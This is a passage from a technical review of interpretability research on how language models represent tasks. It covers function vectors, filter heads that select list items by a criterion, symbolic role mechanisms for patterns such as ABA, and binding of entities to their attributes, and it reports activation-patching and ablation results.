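In every model, the instruction heads have a larger effect with examples than the example heads have with instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that instructions use heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, whereas the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions. But the best heads have much larger effects with examples than with instructions, and the comparison reverses when effects are measured relative to the best heads in each setting. The instruction heads achieve 16 to 25 per cent of the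 example heads' effect with examples, while the example heads achieve 28 to 50 per cent of the instruction heads' effect with instructions. The asymmetry is therefore only weak evidence that one mechanism is more basic than the other.

Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, except in the base 8B model. This suggests that each vector carries information the other lacks, which is further evidence for two representations. However, adding two vectors also makes the intervention larger. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, and in some models and tests this did about as well as adding both. Since a second copy contains no new information, some of the benefit must come from the size of the intervention. The effect of doubling was weaker when they chose the best layers, so the vectors may still complement each other, but the experiment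 can't measure how much. A fairer comparison would first find the best strength for each single vector, then test whether adding the other one helped.

Examples of the same task can produce very different vectors when their format changes. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, from three kinds of prompt: open-ended examples in English, open-ended examples in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

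Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. They found such heads in layers similar to those containing the function vector heads, but the top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models. They call the sum of the new heads' outputs a concept vector.

One test in Llama 3.1 70B shows the difference between function vectors and concept vectors. The prompt mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French, and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model favoured the beginning of the French word "salé". The antonym function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French examples promoted the beginnings of French opposites such as "doux". The one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of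 an opening bracket by 53 points. All three concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 to 54 points.

However, concept vectors could only strengthen a relation that the examples had already suggested. They had almost no effect when the prompt gave no sign of the task. The components that represent "opposite" most abstractly are therefore not the ones that best make the model produce opposites, at least when it learns the task from examples. Opiełka and colleagues did not test written instructions, but their results make the small overlap reported by Davidson and colleagues less surprising, since an instruction and a list of examples differ in format at least as much as two kinds of example do.

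### When the representation forms and how much it covers

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a usable task representation exists before the last token. The prompts were series of examples marked "Q:" and "A:", given to Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. At each marker token, Li and colleagues trained a probe to identify which of 14 tasks the examples showed. They also patched the token's state into the same position in a prompt without examples, to see whether the model would then perform the task.

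After the first complete example, the probe was almost perfect at every marker, but for most tasks patching worked only at the colon directly before an answer. The state at that colon became more effective with more examples. Li and colleagues conclude that models remain sensitive to the task throughout the prompt, but only form a representation that can drive behaviour "just in time".

This seems to conflict with early encoding, but the experiments differ. Li and colleagues' prompts contained no written instruction, so the model could not have summarised one at its end. A state at "Q" could also contain the task but have no effect in the new prompt if no later attention head retrieves the task from that position. When they moved states from other markers to the final colon, the state from the colon after "Q" partly restored the task, even though the model had not yet read the question at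 that point. Some usable information therefore exists earlier. The small gains that Bigoulaeva and colleagues obtained from the end of an instruction are also consistent with a partial summary that the model completes shortly before it answers.

For some tasks, even the state at the final colon is not enough to recover the models' full accuracy. One such task asks how many of three words are colours, so "snake, gold, indigo" gives "two". The Gemma models improved at this with more examples, but with 32 examples the patched state recovered less than half of their accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires intermediate steps that a patch at one token and one layer cannot restart.

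The state may also cover only the beginning of a task. In one mixed task, the model has to turn "upper, Greece, artists" into "lower, Athens, artistes", which requires an antonym, a capital and a translation. The state from the colon restored only the antonym. For the later parts, Li and colleagues patched the commas in the answer with states from the matching commas in the full prompt. This gave 20 to 46 per cent accuracy on the next item, depending on the model, compared with less than 1 per cent for the state from the colon. Neither helped much with the items after that. The model apparently forms a new representation as it reaches each part. However, when a task repeated one operation or rearranged a whole list, a single patch sometimes supported the entire answer.

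### Combining function vectors, and the case of negation

If function vectors represent tasks in separable parts, it should be possible to build a new task from the vectors of others. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". To make a vector for naming the capital of the last country, they computed

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{copy last}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{copy first}}$$

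Subtracting the vector for copying the first item from the vector for naming the first country's capital should leave the step from country to capital. Adding the vector for copying the last item should then apply that step to the last country. In GPT-J, the resulting vector gave the correct capital 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32 per cent for the model with ten examples in the prompt. But the same method scored 7 per cent for the antonym of the last word and 6 per cent for its French translation, while the model with examples scored 25 and 45 per cent. Selecting a word and transforming it seem to be separable for some transformations and not for others. The result for capitals also shows that a function vector can perform poorly because it was extracted poorly, even when the model does represent the task.

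This matters for the failures that Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) found in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*. One task was to find the negation word in a sentence, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". Another was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates, here "call customer service often". They tested the vectors only on sentences that the model had handled correctly when given ten examples. For the negation word, the vectors restored about 90 per cent accuracy in GPT-J and 80 per cent in Qwen3-4B. For scope, accuracy ranged from 0 to 50 per cent, depending on the model, type of vector and answer format.

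The success with negation words may not show that the vector represents the task. The dataset contained only three such words ("not", "no" and "n't"), so averaging over prompts would not remove the answer from the vector, and a vector could score well just by promoting "not".

Yanaka and Yamamoto offer two explanations for the failures with scope: the models may have trouble recognising a task that requires extracting several words, or they may not learn scope from examples. The length of the answer can't be the whole explanation, because vectors also had little effect in GPT-J with a format that asked only for the last word of the scope. The method of intervention also matters, since task vectors, which replace the residual stream, did better on scope than function vectors, which are added to it and leave earlier results in place.

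## How a stated criterion selects items from a list

Finding the negation word in a sentence is a selection task because the model has to pick out an answer that is already in the prompt. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied selection in a simpler setting. A typical prompt contains the list "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", followed by an instruction to find the fruit among these options, and ends with "Answer:". The correct answer is "Peach".

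Researchers have traced language models' ability to pick out list items that meet a criterion largely to a small group of attention heads in the middle layers. They call these filter heads, after the programming function that returns the members of a collection that meet a condition. At the last token, a filter head's query vector encodes the criterion, such as "is a fruit". Each item's key vector encodes the item's meaning. The head attends most to the item whose key best matches the query, such as "Peach", and so brings information about that item to the position where the model produces its answer.

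### A worked example of matching

In this invented example, queries and keys have only four entries, which stand roughly for being edible, fitting in a hand, carrying passengers and being manufactured. Real vectors are much longer, and their entries rarely have such clear meanings. Let the query for "find the fruit" be (2, 1, −1, 0).

| Item | Invented key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Share of attention |
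|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 7 | 3.5 | 94.6% |
| Bus | (0, 0, 3, 1) | −3 | −1.5 | 0.6% |
| Pen | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 4.7% |

If the instruction is "find the vehicle" instead, the query might be (−1, 0, 2, 1). The keys don't change, but "Peach" and "Bus" swap scores, and "Bus" now gets 94.6 per cent of the attention. A single head can therefore apply many criteria to many lists, as long as queries and keys use the same code.

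### Moving a criterion to another prompt

If the query vector holds the criterion, moving it into a different prompt should make the model apply the same criterion there. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this mainly in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3 model with 70 billion parameters (Llama-70B). In one example, the source prompt asks for a fruit, and the destination prompt asks for the vehicle among "Binder, Peach, Watch, Scooter, Phone". The model normally answers the destination prompt with "Scooter". They saved the filter heads' query vectors at the end of the source prompt and wrote them into the same heads at the end of the destination prompt. The model should then answer "Peach", even though the destination prompt still asks for a vehicle. The two lists have no items in common, so the model can't succeed by repeating the source prompt's answer.

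They measured success with what they call the causality score. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the destination list, $\mathcal{H}$ the set of patched heads and $c_{\text{targ}}$ the item in the destination list that meets the source prompt's criterion. The model's choice after patching is

$$c^* = \underset{c\in\mathcal{C}}{\arg\max}\; P\left(c \mid p_{\text{dest}},\; q_h := q_h^{\text{src}} \text{ for all } h\in\mathcal{H}\right)$$

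The score is the share of prompt pairs for which $c^* = c_{\text{targ}}$. It compares only the items in the list, so the target doesn't have to be the model's most likely next token overall. Patching randomly chosen heads gave a score of 0.00.

Patching one head at a time usually did not change the answer, probably because the other filter heads still held the old criterion. The researchers therefore gave every head an on/off switch and trained all the switches together on 1,024 examples. The training raised the target's logit, lowered those of the other items and penalised each head that was switched on. For selection by type of object, 79 heads remained on, less than 2 per cent of the total. The researchers then computed scores on 512 examples that the unpatched model answered correctly.

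The queries also carry some information about position. In early tests, when the patch failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same position as the source prompt's answer. Averaging the queries over versions of the source prompt with the answer in different positions raised scores by 7 to 10 points, and the main results use these averages.

### Which criteria the heads can apply

The training selected heads for the same effect that the score measures, so a high score for types of object partly reflects that selection. The results for other criteria, using the same heads, are better evidence of how general the mechanism is. The table also shows results from Gemma-27B, for which the researchers repeated the search for heads.

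| Criterion | Example | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of object | find the fruit | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| Profession | who is an actor | 0.836 | 0.770 |
| Country of a landmark | which is in Peru | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| Nationality | who is from China | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| Rhyme | which rhymes with "glue" | 0.041 | 0.018 |

Heads chosen for picking out fruit and vehicles work almost as well for picking out actors, so they are not specialised for types of object. Changes in wording also make little difference. In Gemma-27B, scores stayed between 0.76 and 0.85 when the researchers moved queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. In Llama-70B, the score was still close to 0.8 when the list contained seven wrong items. Much longer lists could be harder. D'Angelo et al. (2026) found in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* that attention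 far back in a text finds exact word matches, which is little help when the question uses the word "fruit" and the list contains "peach".

Llama-70B answers at least 99 per cent of the nationality and landmark questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the lower scores for these two categories. The keys seem to be part of the problem. When the prompt began with "Recall the nationality of these people", the score for nationality rose from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar line raised the score for landmarks from 0.576 to 0.670. A filter head can only match what an item's state already contains, and a person's nationality may be less prominent there than their profession.

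For rhymes, the score is close to zero even on questions that the model gets right, so the model must answer them in some other way. The heads' usual attention pattern also broke down for counting letters and for alphabetical order. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In all of them, the probes could read a word's last letter from the word's own tokens. About 70 per cent of this signal was already present in the token embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. If the same is true of Llama-70B, its representations of the items contain information about spelling, but the filter heads don't select by it.

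To test whether the query encodes a criterion or a particular answer, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source prompts with no correct answer, such as a request for a fruit in a list without any. If the source prompt's answer were "Plum", a query that represented only plums would also match "Peach" better than "Watch". The score without a correct answer was still 0.80, so most of the effect doesn't depend on a specific fruit.

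To test the role of the keys, the researchers patched in the source query as before and also swapped the keys of two items in the destination list. In the invented example, giving the key of "Peach" to "Pen" would send the head's attention to "Pen", although the rest of that item's state is unchanged. The model chose the item with the swapped-in key in 78.3 per cent of cases. The heads therefore find items through the meaning in the items' keys.

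The researchers also added the queries for two criteria, such as "find the fruit" and "find the vehicle", and patched the sum into a prompt that asked for something else. Each list contained one item that met either criterion, and the model chose it 65 per cent of the time. The invented vectors show why this can work. The two queries add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives "Peach" and "Bus" 42 per cent of the attention each and "Pen" 16 per cent. The preference for matching items is weaker than with a single criterion because each item's low score on one criterion partly cancels its high score on the other. Sen Sharma and colleagues interpret the sum as a logical "or". But a sum of match scores would tend to favour an item that met both criteria, so it may be closer to a total score for how well an item fits.

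### Which tasks depend on filter heads

Sen Sharma and colleagues located attention heads separately for each of six tasks, then disabled them. A disabled head could attend from the last token only to the start-of-text marker. The table gives accuracy on examples that the intact model answered correctly.

| Task | Heads disabled | Without filter heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
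| Give the letter of the matching option | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

Selection clearly depends on these heads, but the multiple-choice score of 0.4 per cent suggests that they may do more than apply a criterion. Guessing among six options would give about 17 per cent, so the model was probably no longer answering with one of the options' letters in any sensible way. A separate experiment suggested that the heads pass on both the selected item and its position in the list, but the researchers consider this result inconclusive.

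Performance on counting and existence checks barely declined. Sen Sharma and colleagues take this to mean that the model counts matches without filtering the list in the same way, but their procedure may have missed the heads that matter. They found only 21 heads for existence checks, and transplanting those heads' queries had little effect even on that task. They also looked for heads only at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed any matching that takes place earlier.

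Heads located for one of the four selection tasks generally transferred to the others, scoring at least 0.70, except those located with multiple-choice questions. The selection heads failed at counting, although heads located for counting worked to some extent for selection. Query vectors transferred less well than heads. A query from a request for the first or last fruit worked poorly on other tasks, apparently because the vector mixes "fruit" with "first" or "last".

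The same filter heads can therefore apply many different criteria, but mainly to pick out items by meaning. On their project page, Sen Sharma and colleagues call what the heads encode "abstract filtering rules", though a vector computed anew for each prompt need not be a rule in any stronger sense. Filter heads are also largely separate from the heads that supply function vectors, since only 7 of the 79 filter heads do both. Disabling the function vector heads left accuracy at 88 per cent.

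### Lazy and eager evaluation

All these results come from prompts that give the list before the question. Llama-70B is equally accurate (99.3 per cent) when the question comes first, as in "Which object from the following list is a music instrument? Options: Printer, Highlighter, Ukulele". But transplanting the filter heads' queries between two question-first prompts has almost no effect. In Gemma-27B, the score falls from 0.824 with the question last to 0.055 with the question first.

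Sen Sharma and colleagues explain this with a distinction from programming between lazy evaluation, which computes a result only when it is needed, and eager evaluation, which computes it as soon as possible. If the list comes first, the model has no criterion to apply while reading the items, so it checks them lazily, when it has to answer. If the question comes first, each item's tokens can attend to it. The model can then check "Ukulele" as it reads the word and store the result in that item's state as a match flag, so that it only has to find the flagged item when it answers.

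To test this, the researchers removed any flags by replacing every item's state with the state of the same word in neutral text. Accuracy dropped to 46 per cent when the question came before the list, but was still 96 per cent when the question came after it, so the replacement itself has little effect on accuracy. When the question came first, the model must have stored something about it in the items' states.

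In a more demanding experiment, they placed a flag on a wrong item. Their conference slides illustrate this with the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". With "vehicle" as the destination criterion, the steps are as follows.

1. The model processes a prompt that asks for the vehicle and then gives the list. Left alone, it would answer "Truck".
2. The experimenter replaces the states of "Monkey" at every layer with states from a prompt that asked for an animal. "Monkey" should now carry a flag.
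3. Every other item gets states from a prompt whose criterion it did not meet. The states of "Watch", for example, come from a prompt that asked for furniture. "Truck" loses its flag in the same way.
4. At one layer at a time, the experimenter also copies the states of the prompt's last two tokens from a run that asked for the fruit in the same list, and records which item the model ranks highest.

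When the copying in step 4 was done in early layers, the model consistently chose the item with the planted flag, "Monkey" in this example. Copying in those layers has little effect by itself, so the choice must come from the flags. In late layers, step 4 copies the finished answer, "Peach". In question-last prompts, steps 2 and 3 made almost no difference.

The monkey is neither a vehicle nor a fruit. If the model had checked the items again at the end, it would have found the truck, whose states still carry the word's meaning. Instead, it relied on a sign that "Monkey" had matched, without checking what it had matched. The experiment does not show how the network encodes this sign, which could be a dedicated yes/no signal or a trace of how closely an item relates to the words of the question. Multiple-choice questions offer a possible parallel. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues,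 2026) reports that a few heads copy whichever option they attend to, and that a single feature in the options' states steers them.

The model switches only partly from one method to the other. Llama-70B's filter heads still encode the criterion to some extent when the question comes first. When the researchers patched queries from question-first prompts into question-last prompts, the model still sometimes applied the transplanted criterion, though less often than with queries from question-last prompts. In Gemma-27B, this transfer scored 0.190. Transfer in the opposite direction, from question-last to question-first prompts, scored 0.412, so a strong enough query can sometimes override the flags. Accuracy without the flags was 46 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing from a list of five, which also suggests that a weaker lazy check continues alongside the eager one.

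Eager evaluation may not extend to spelling. In a test specified in advance, Acharya and colleagues found that putting a question about a word's letters before the word changed how the word's tokens encoded those letters no more than any other change to the preceding text would. The question had an effect mainly at the answer position, where its effect in the later layers was greater in larger models. However, the probes tested for the letters themselves, so they could have missed a flag that recorded only whether the word met a criterion.

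### The same match in images

Most of the evidence for filter heads comes from one team, which also found them in Llama-8B and Gemma-9B. An overlapping group, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), extended the work to pictures and another model family in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of panels containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?"

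The source and destination runs differed in both image and question, and the researchers chose the letters so that each kind of copied information would produce a different answer. When they copied the queries of eight heads at the word for the shape, the model found the source question's shape in the destination image and gave its letter in 81.0 per cent of cases. When they gave eight heads the source image's keys instead, the model selected the place where the source image had the destination question's shape (83.1 per cent). Copying both queries and keys made the model select the location chosen in the source run in 95.0 per cent of cases. Here too, the query represents what to look for and the keys represent what is available.

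The timing differs from both the lazy and the eager case. The model has already processed the image when the question arrives, so it cannot mark panels in advance. It finds the panel at the word "star", before the answer is due. Another group of heads then carries only the panel's location to the final colon, where the model reads the letter.

Gandikota and colleagues also asked the model for the letter inside each star when several panels contained one. A query that matches every star equally would not determine which letter to write next. They found that the comma after each written letter holds a marker of how far along the strip the model has got. When they copied the state of a comma whose marker should mean "done up to the fourth panel" into a run that had not yet written anything, the model continued with the first star after that panel in 98.4 per cent of cases.

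### When the order does affect accuracy

Llama-70B can find a fruit equally well in either order, but order matters more in some other tasks. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about short passages. Average accuracy was 69.3 per cent when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5 per cent when it came last. With the passage last, the models did hardly better than with no passage.

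Options that come before the passage cannot attend to it, so their states cannot record which option the passage supports. Ok and Lee found that putting the passage first gave higher accuracy, but accuracy in that order fell by 26.8 points when they stopped the options from attending to the passage. With the options first, replacing their states with those from the passage-first order raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) repeats the whole prompt, which improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none when the models answered without reasoning first.

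Choosing the option that a passage supports probably works differently from finding a fruit because the items' states must contain different information. "Peach" means a fruit in almost any context, so its key can encode that before the model reads the question. Whether a passage supports an option depends on the passage, and if the model read the option first, the option's state contains no information about the passage. Llama-70B did better when the instruction to recall people's nationality came before their names, which fits this explanation.

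However, marking the items early is not always enough. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti et al., 2026) found that four of five vision-language models did worse when the question came before the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, putting the question first did shift the states of the image tokens towards the question's subject, but the model hardly attended to the question itself at the end of the prompt. Blocking that attention lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last, but did not lower it when the question came first.

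The questions in these blocking tests were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an adult in the picture was chasing a child. A flag on part of the image cannot determine the answer the way a flag on "Ukulele" determines which word to output, so the model may need the question's wording again when it answers. Repeating the question after the image recovered most of the lost accuracy.

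## How abstract roles are filled with particular words

Filter heads pick out an item by its meaning, so they don't help with an instruction such as "repeat the first word". The first word could be anything, even a meaningless string, and the model has to output it because of its position in the input. The instruction specifies a role, and each input supplies the word that fills it. To follow the instruction reliably, a model needs a representation of the role that doesn't depend on the word, and a way to get from the role to the word.

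In the main experiments on roles, the model has to infer patterns from examples instead of following written instructions, so the results apply only partly to instructions.

### From words to roles and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied two patterns of three tokens. In an ABA sequence the third token repeats the first, and in an ABB sequence it repeats the second. They filled the patterns with random tokens so that a model could not get the answer from associations learned in training. One prompt consists of the examples "iac ^ ilege ^ iac" and "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest", followed by the unfinished "ks ^ ixe ^". Both examples are ABA, so the answer is "ks". The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 95 per cent of such two-example prompts correctly.

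In Yang and colleagues' account, the model reaches "ks" in three steps, and a different group of attention heads performs each one.

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the last token of each example. The query at the second "iac" matches the key at the first "iac" because the tokens are the same. The value that the head brings back mainly carries the matching token's position within the example, not the token itself. The state at the second "iac" now contains something like "same as the first item", which the researchers call the variable A. The same happens at the second "ptest".
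2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the final "^", where the model has to answer. They attend to the last token of each example and collect the variable they find there. Both examples end in A, so the heads predict that A comes next. At this point the model has a role but no word.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, also act at the final "^". Their query represents A and matches the key at "ks", which fills that role in the unfinished sequence. Their value carries the token "ks" forward as the answer.

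If the examples had been ABB, the first step would have produced the variable B, and the retrieval heads would have attended to "ixe".

The last token of an example has both an identity and a role, so an ordinary patch at that token could transfer either. Yang and colleagues separated the two with paired prompts. With the tokens above, the prompts would look like this.

| Prompt | Examples | Unfinished sequence | Correct answer |
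|---|---|---|---|
| P (ABA) | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Q (ABB) | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| R (ABA) | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The examples in P and Q end in the same tokens, "iac" and "ptest", and both prompts have the same correct answer, but those tokens fill role A in P and role B in Q. Suppose an experimenter patches a head's output from Q into P. If the output carries only the token, nothing should change. If it carries the role, the model should apply ABB to "ks ixe" and answer "ixe", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. Such patches pushed the model towards "ixe" when they were made in early layers at the end of each example, and in middle layers at the final position. P and R follow the same rule but have different answers, so patching between them shows where the model handles the literal token. Those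 patches had their effect in later layers, also at the final position.

Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. Disabling the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers did so only when almost every head was disabled.

The roles are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads still contain some information about the particular tokens. But a classifier trained on these outputs to tell ABA from ABB was more than 98 per cent accurate on prompts with new tokens, so part of the representation doesn't depend on which tokens are used. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues suggested that the remaining information about tokens might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logical form is the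 same.

"Variable A" could also be read more simply as "the first item", because the token in role A always comes first in these patterns and both readings predict the same results. The difference hardly matters for an instruction like "repeat the first word", but it does matter for the dispute over whether such representations are symbols. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in letter-string puzzles and in verbal analogies based on antonyms and synonyms, where copying an item from a fixed position would not be enough. For the verbal analogies, however, the heads' scores had low or negative correlations with their scores on the other tasks. The three stages therefore seem to be general, but the heads that implement them are partly specific to the task. Among 13 models from four families, only the GPT-2 models showed no clear evidence of symbol abstraction heads, and they also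 performed poorly on the ABA and ABB patterns.

### What carries over to written instructions

Symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that supply function vectors. Across heads, the scores for these two roles had a correlation of 0.86. If a function vector can replace the predicted abstract role, the model should be able to retrieve the right word without having seen any examples.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this in Gemma 2-2B. The model was right 17 per cent of the time with one ABA example and 99 per cent with ten. Patching the outputs of all three kinds of head from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy to 88 per cent. Wessel then removed the examples, leaving only two tokens and their separators in the prompt. Patching 7 symbolic induction heads and 9 retrieval heads raised the share of ABA answers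 from 1 to 56 per cent. Given the same two tokens, the model answered with the first if the patch came from ABA examples and with the second if it came from ABB examples.

A function vector built from ten-example prompts and multiplied by 25 did better still. Adding it to prompts without examples raised the share of ABA answers from 1 to 86 per cent. The share was still 65 per cent with the symbolic induction heads disabled, but only 13 per cent with the retrieval heads disabled. The vector can therefore largely replace the symbolic induction heads, which work out the role, but not the retrieval heads, which fetch the word.

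So retrieval does not depend on examples as long as something else indicates the role. A written instruction could do this, although neither Yang and colleagues nor Wessel tested one. Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples rely mostly on different heads, so when the model is given an instruction, heads other than the symbolic induction heads may well indicate the role. Instructions and examples seem more likely to share the retrieval step, because any request for a word in a given role requires the model to find that word.

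### Which training data produce roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out what makes them develop roles. Most were transformers with GPT-2's 12-layer design. Each prompt had one ABA or ABB example and two tokens to complete. These models developed symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, with the same attention pattern as those in the large language models.

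To measure how far a network relied on a general representation of roles, Li and Webb swapped the role at the example's last token. For an ABA prompt, they changed the residual stream there at every layer $\ell$:

$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat e_{A,\ell} + \hat e_{B,\ell}$$

Here $\hat e_{A,\ell}$ and $\hat e_{B,\ell}$ are the average states at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts. Both sets use the same tokens, so the difference between the averages should contain the role and little else. The flip rate is the share of test prompts for which the altered network gives the opposite rule's answer. A high flip rate means that one fixed change of role works regardless of the prompt's tokens.

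| What the researchers varied | Setting | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, with two rules | 50 tokens | 0% |
| | 100 tokens | 5% |
| | 500 tokens or more | near 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% |
| | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that always keep one role | none | 98% |
| | all | near 0% |
| Distinct training prompts | 200 | near 0% |
| | 100,000 or more | 100% |

More varied data led to higher flip rates in every comparison. The result for 200 prompts is the least interesting because those networks memorised their training data and failed on new prompts. The networks with a vocabulary of 100 solved new prompts but hardly responded to the role swap. They must have used a method tied more closely to particular tokens, so correct answers to new inputs don't prove that a network represents roles in general terms.

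The comparison between two and ten rules also changes the length of the patterns, from three tokens to five, as in ABCBA. Either the added length or the added variety of the examples could have discouraged shortcuts.

When every token kept one role throughout training, a network could learn which tokens are "A tokens" and which are "B tokens" without comparing the items in an example. Li and Webb checked for this by exchanging the two groups at test time. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed this test, while those with larger vocabularies still answered correctly. But a network could pass without a general notion of roles by choosing whichever of the two final tokens belongs to the same group as the example's last token. This method still works after the groups are exchanged.

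The flip rate also depends on how long a network has trained. The researchers measured the rates for different vocabularies when each network first reached 95 per cent accuracy. In networks with only 50 or 100 tokens, the rate rose sharply after much more training. A two-layer network with 50 tokens had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it became accurate, perhaps because it was too small to learn the shortcut. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) reports a similar progression in a transformer that had to follow chains of variable assignments. The transformer first guessed at random, then favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chains.

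The transformer design was not necessary. Li and Webb removed several features that seem useful for representing roles, such as the separation of queries, keys and values, and flip rates stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. A network of only MLP layers, with no attention, reached 100 per cent in all five runs. However, this network has no separate state for each token, so the researchers had to add the role difference to its entire internal state. The result shows that one fixed change can switch the rule for any tokens, but it does not show where or how the network represents roles.

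The trained transformers also applied the rule differently from Llama, without developing symbolic induction or retrieval heads. By the early layers, the state at the final position already contained both candidate tokens, each in its own subspace (a set of directions in the vector). Over the following layers, these subspaces rotated if the example was ABA but not if it was ABB. The rotation moved the correct token into the directions that determine the output.

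The evidence for a rotation comes from probes and from the paths that the states follow through the layers, not from an intervention on the rotation itself. In the first five layers, a probe trained on one rule and tested on the other tracked a token's role. From layer 7 onwards, it tracked whether the token was the correct answer. Two networks can thus infer a rule in much the same way but apply it differently. Li and Webb suspect that the heads found in Llama only develop with more varied rules, but they have not tested this.

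### Binding attributes to entities

Retrieval heads can only find "ks" if something in its state marks it as the filler of role A. Tracking such associations is called binding, and researchers have mostly studied it with people or objects and their attributes. If a prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, a model has to connect Bob with Bangkok, not Paris. The model can't have learned this connection in training, because it exists only in the prompt.

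Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach matching labels, which they call binding IDs, to the members of a pair. Each label is a vector added to the content of a state:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The left equation gives the state of an entity $e$, such as Alice, in pair number $k$, and the right one gives the state of an attribute $a$, such as France. The $f$ terms represent the content, and the $b$ terms are the labels.

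In LLaMA-30B, the researchers estimated the difference between the labels of the first and second pair, then used it to swap the labels of the two countries. Accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, because the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. When they also swapped the names' labels, accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

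Labels taken from one task also worked in another. In contexts with three pairs, where guessing would give 33 per cent accuracy, label differences from the capitals task gave 88 per cent, and those from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. But the model has difficulty telling apart labels that are close together in the vector space, which could become a problem when a prompt contains many pairs.

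### How models look up a binding

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how models use such labels to answer questions about stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers describe two steps, called lookbacks.

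1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. The state at "coffee" holds copies of the marks for Carla and the cup, together with the drink's own mark, "second". The question brings the marks for Carla and the cup to the final token, where attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and retrieves "second".
2. The final token now holds a pointer to the second drink. Attention matches this pointer with the same mark at "coffee" and retrieves the word.

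To test the second step, the researchers patched the final token from a story in which Carla is mentioned first and has tea. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, patching after layer 56 changed "coffee" to "tea", so by then the state contained the answer. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer". The copied state evidently contained only "first drink", which is tea in the story it came from and beer in the story it was copied into. In the ABA task, too, the model determines the role before it retrieves the word.

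Unlike the ABA prompts, these prompts contained written instructions, such as "answer 'unknown' when a character could not know", followed by a question in ordinary language. They are therefore better evidence that models also retrieve words through abstract pointers when given a request in words, although the experiment didn't trace how the model processed the instructions.

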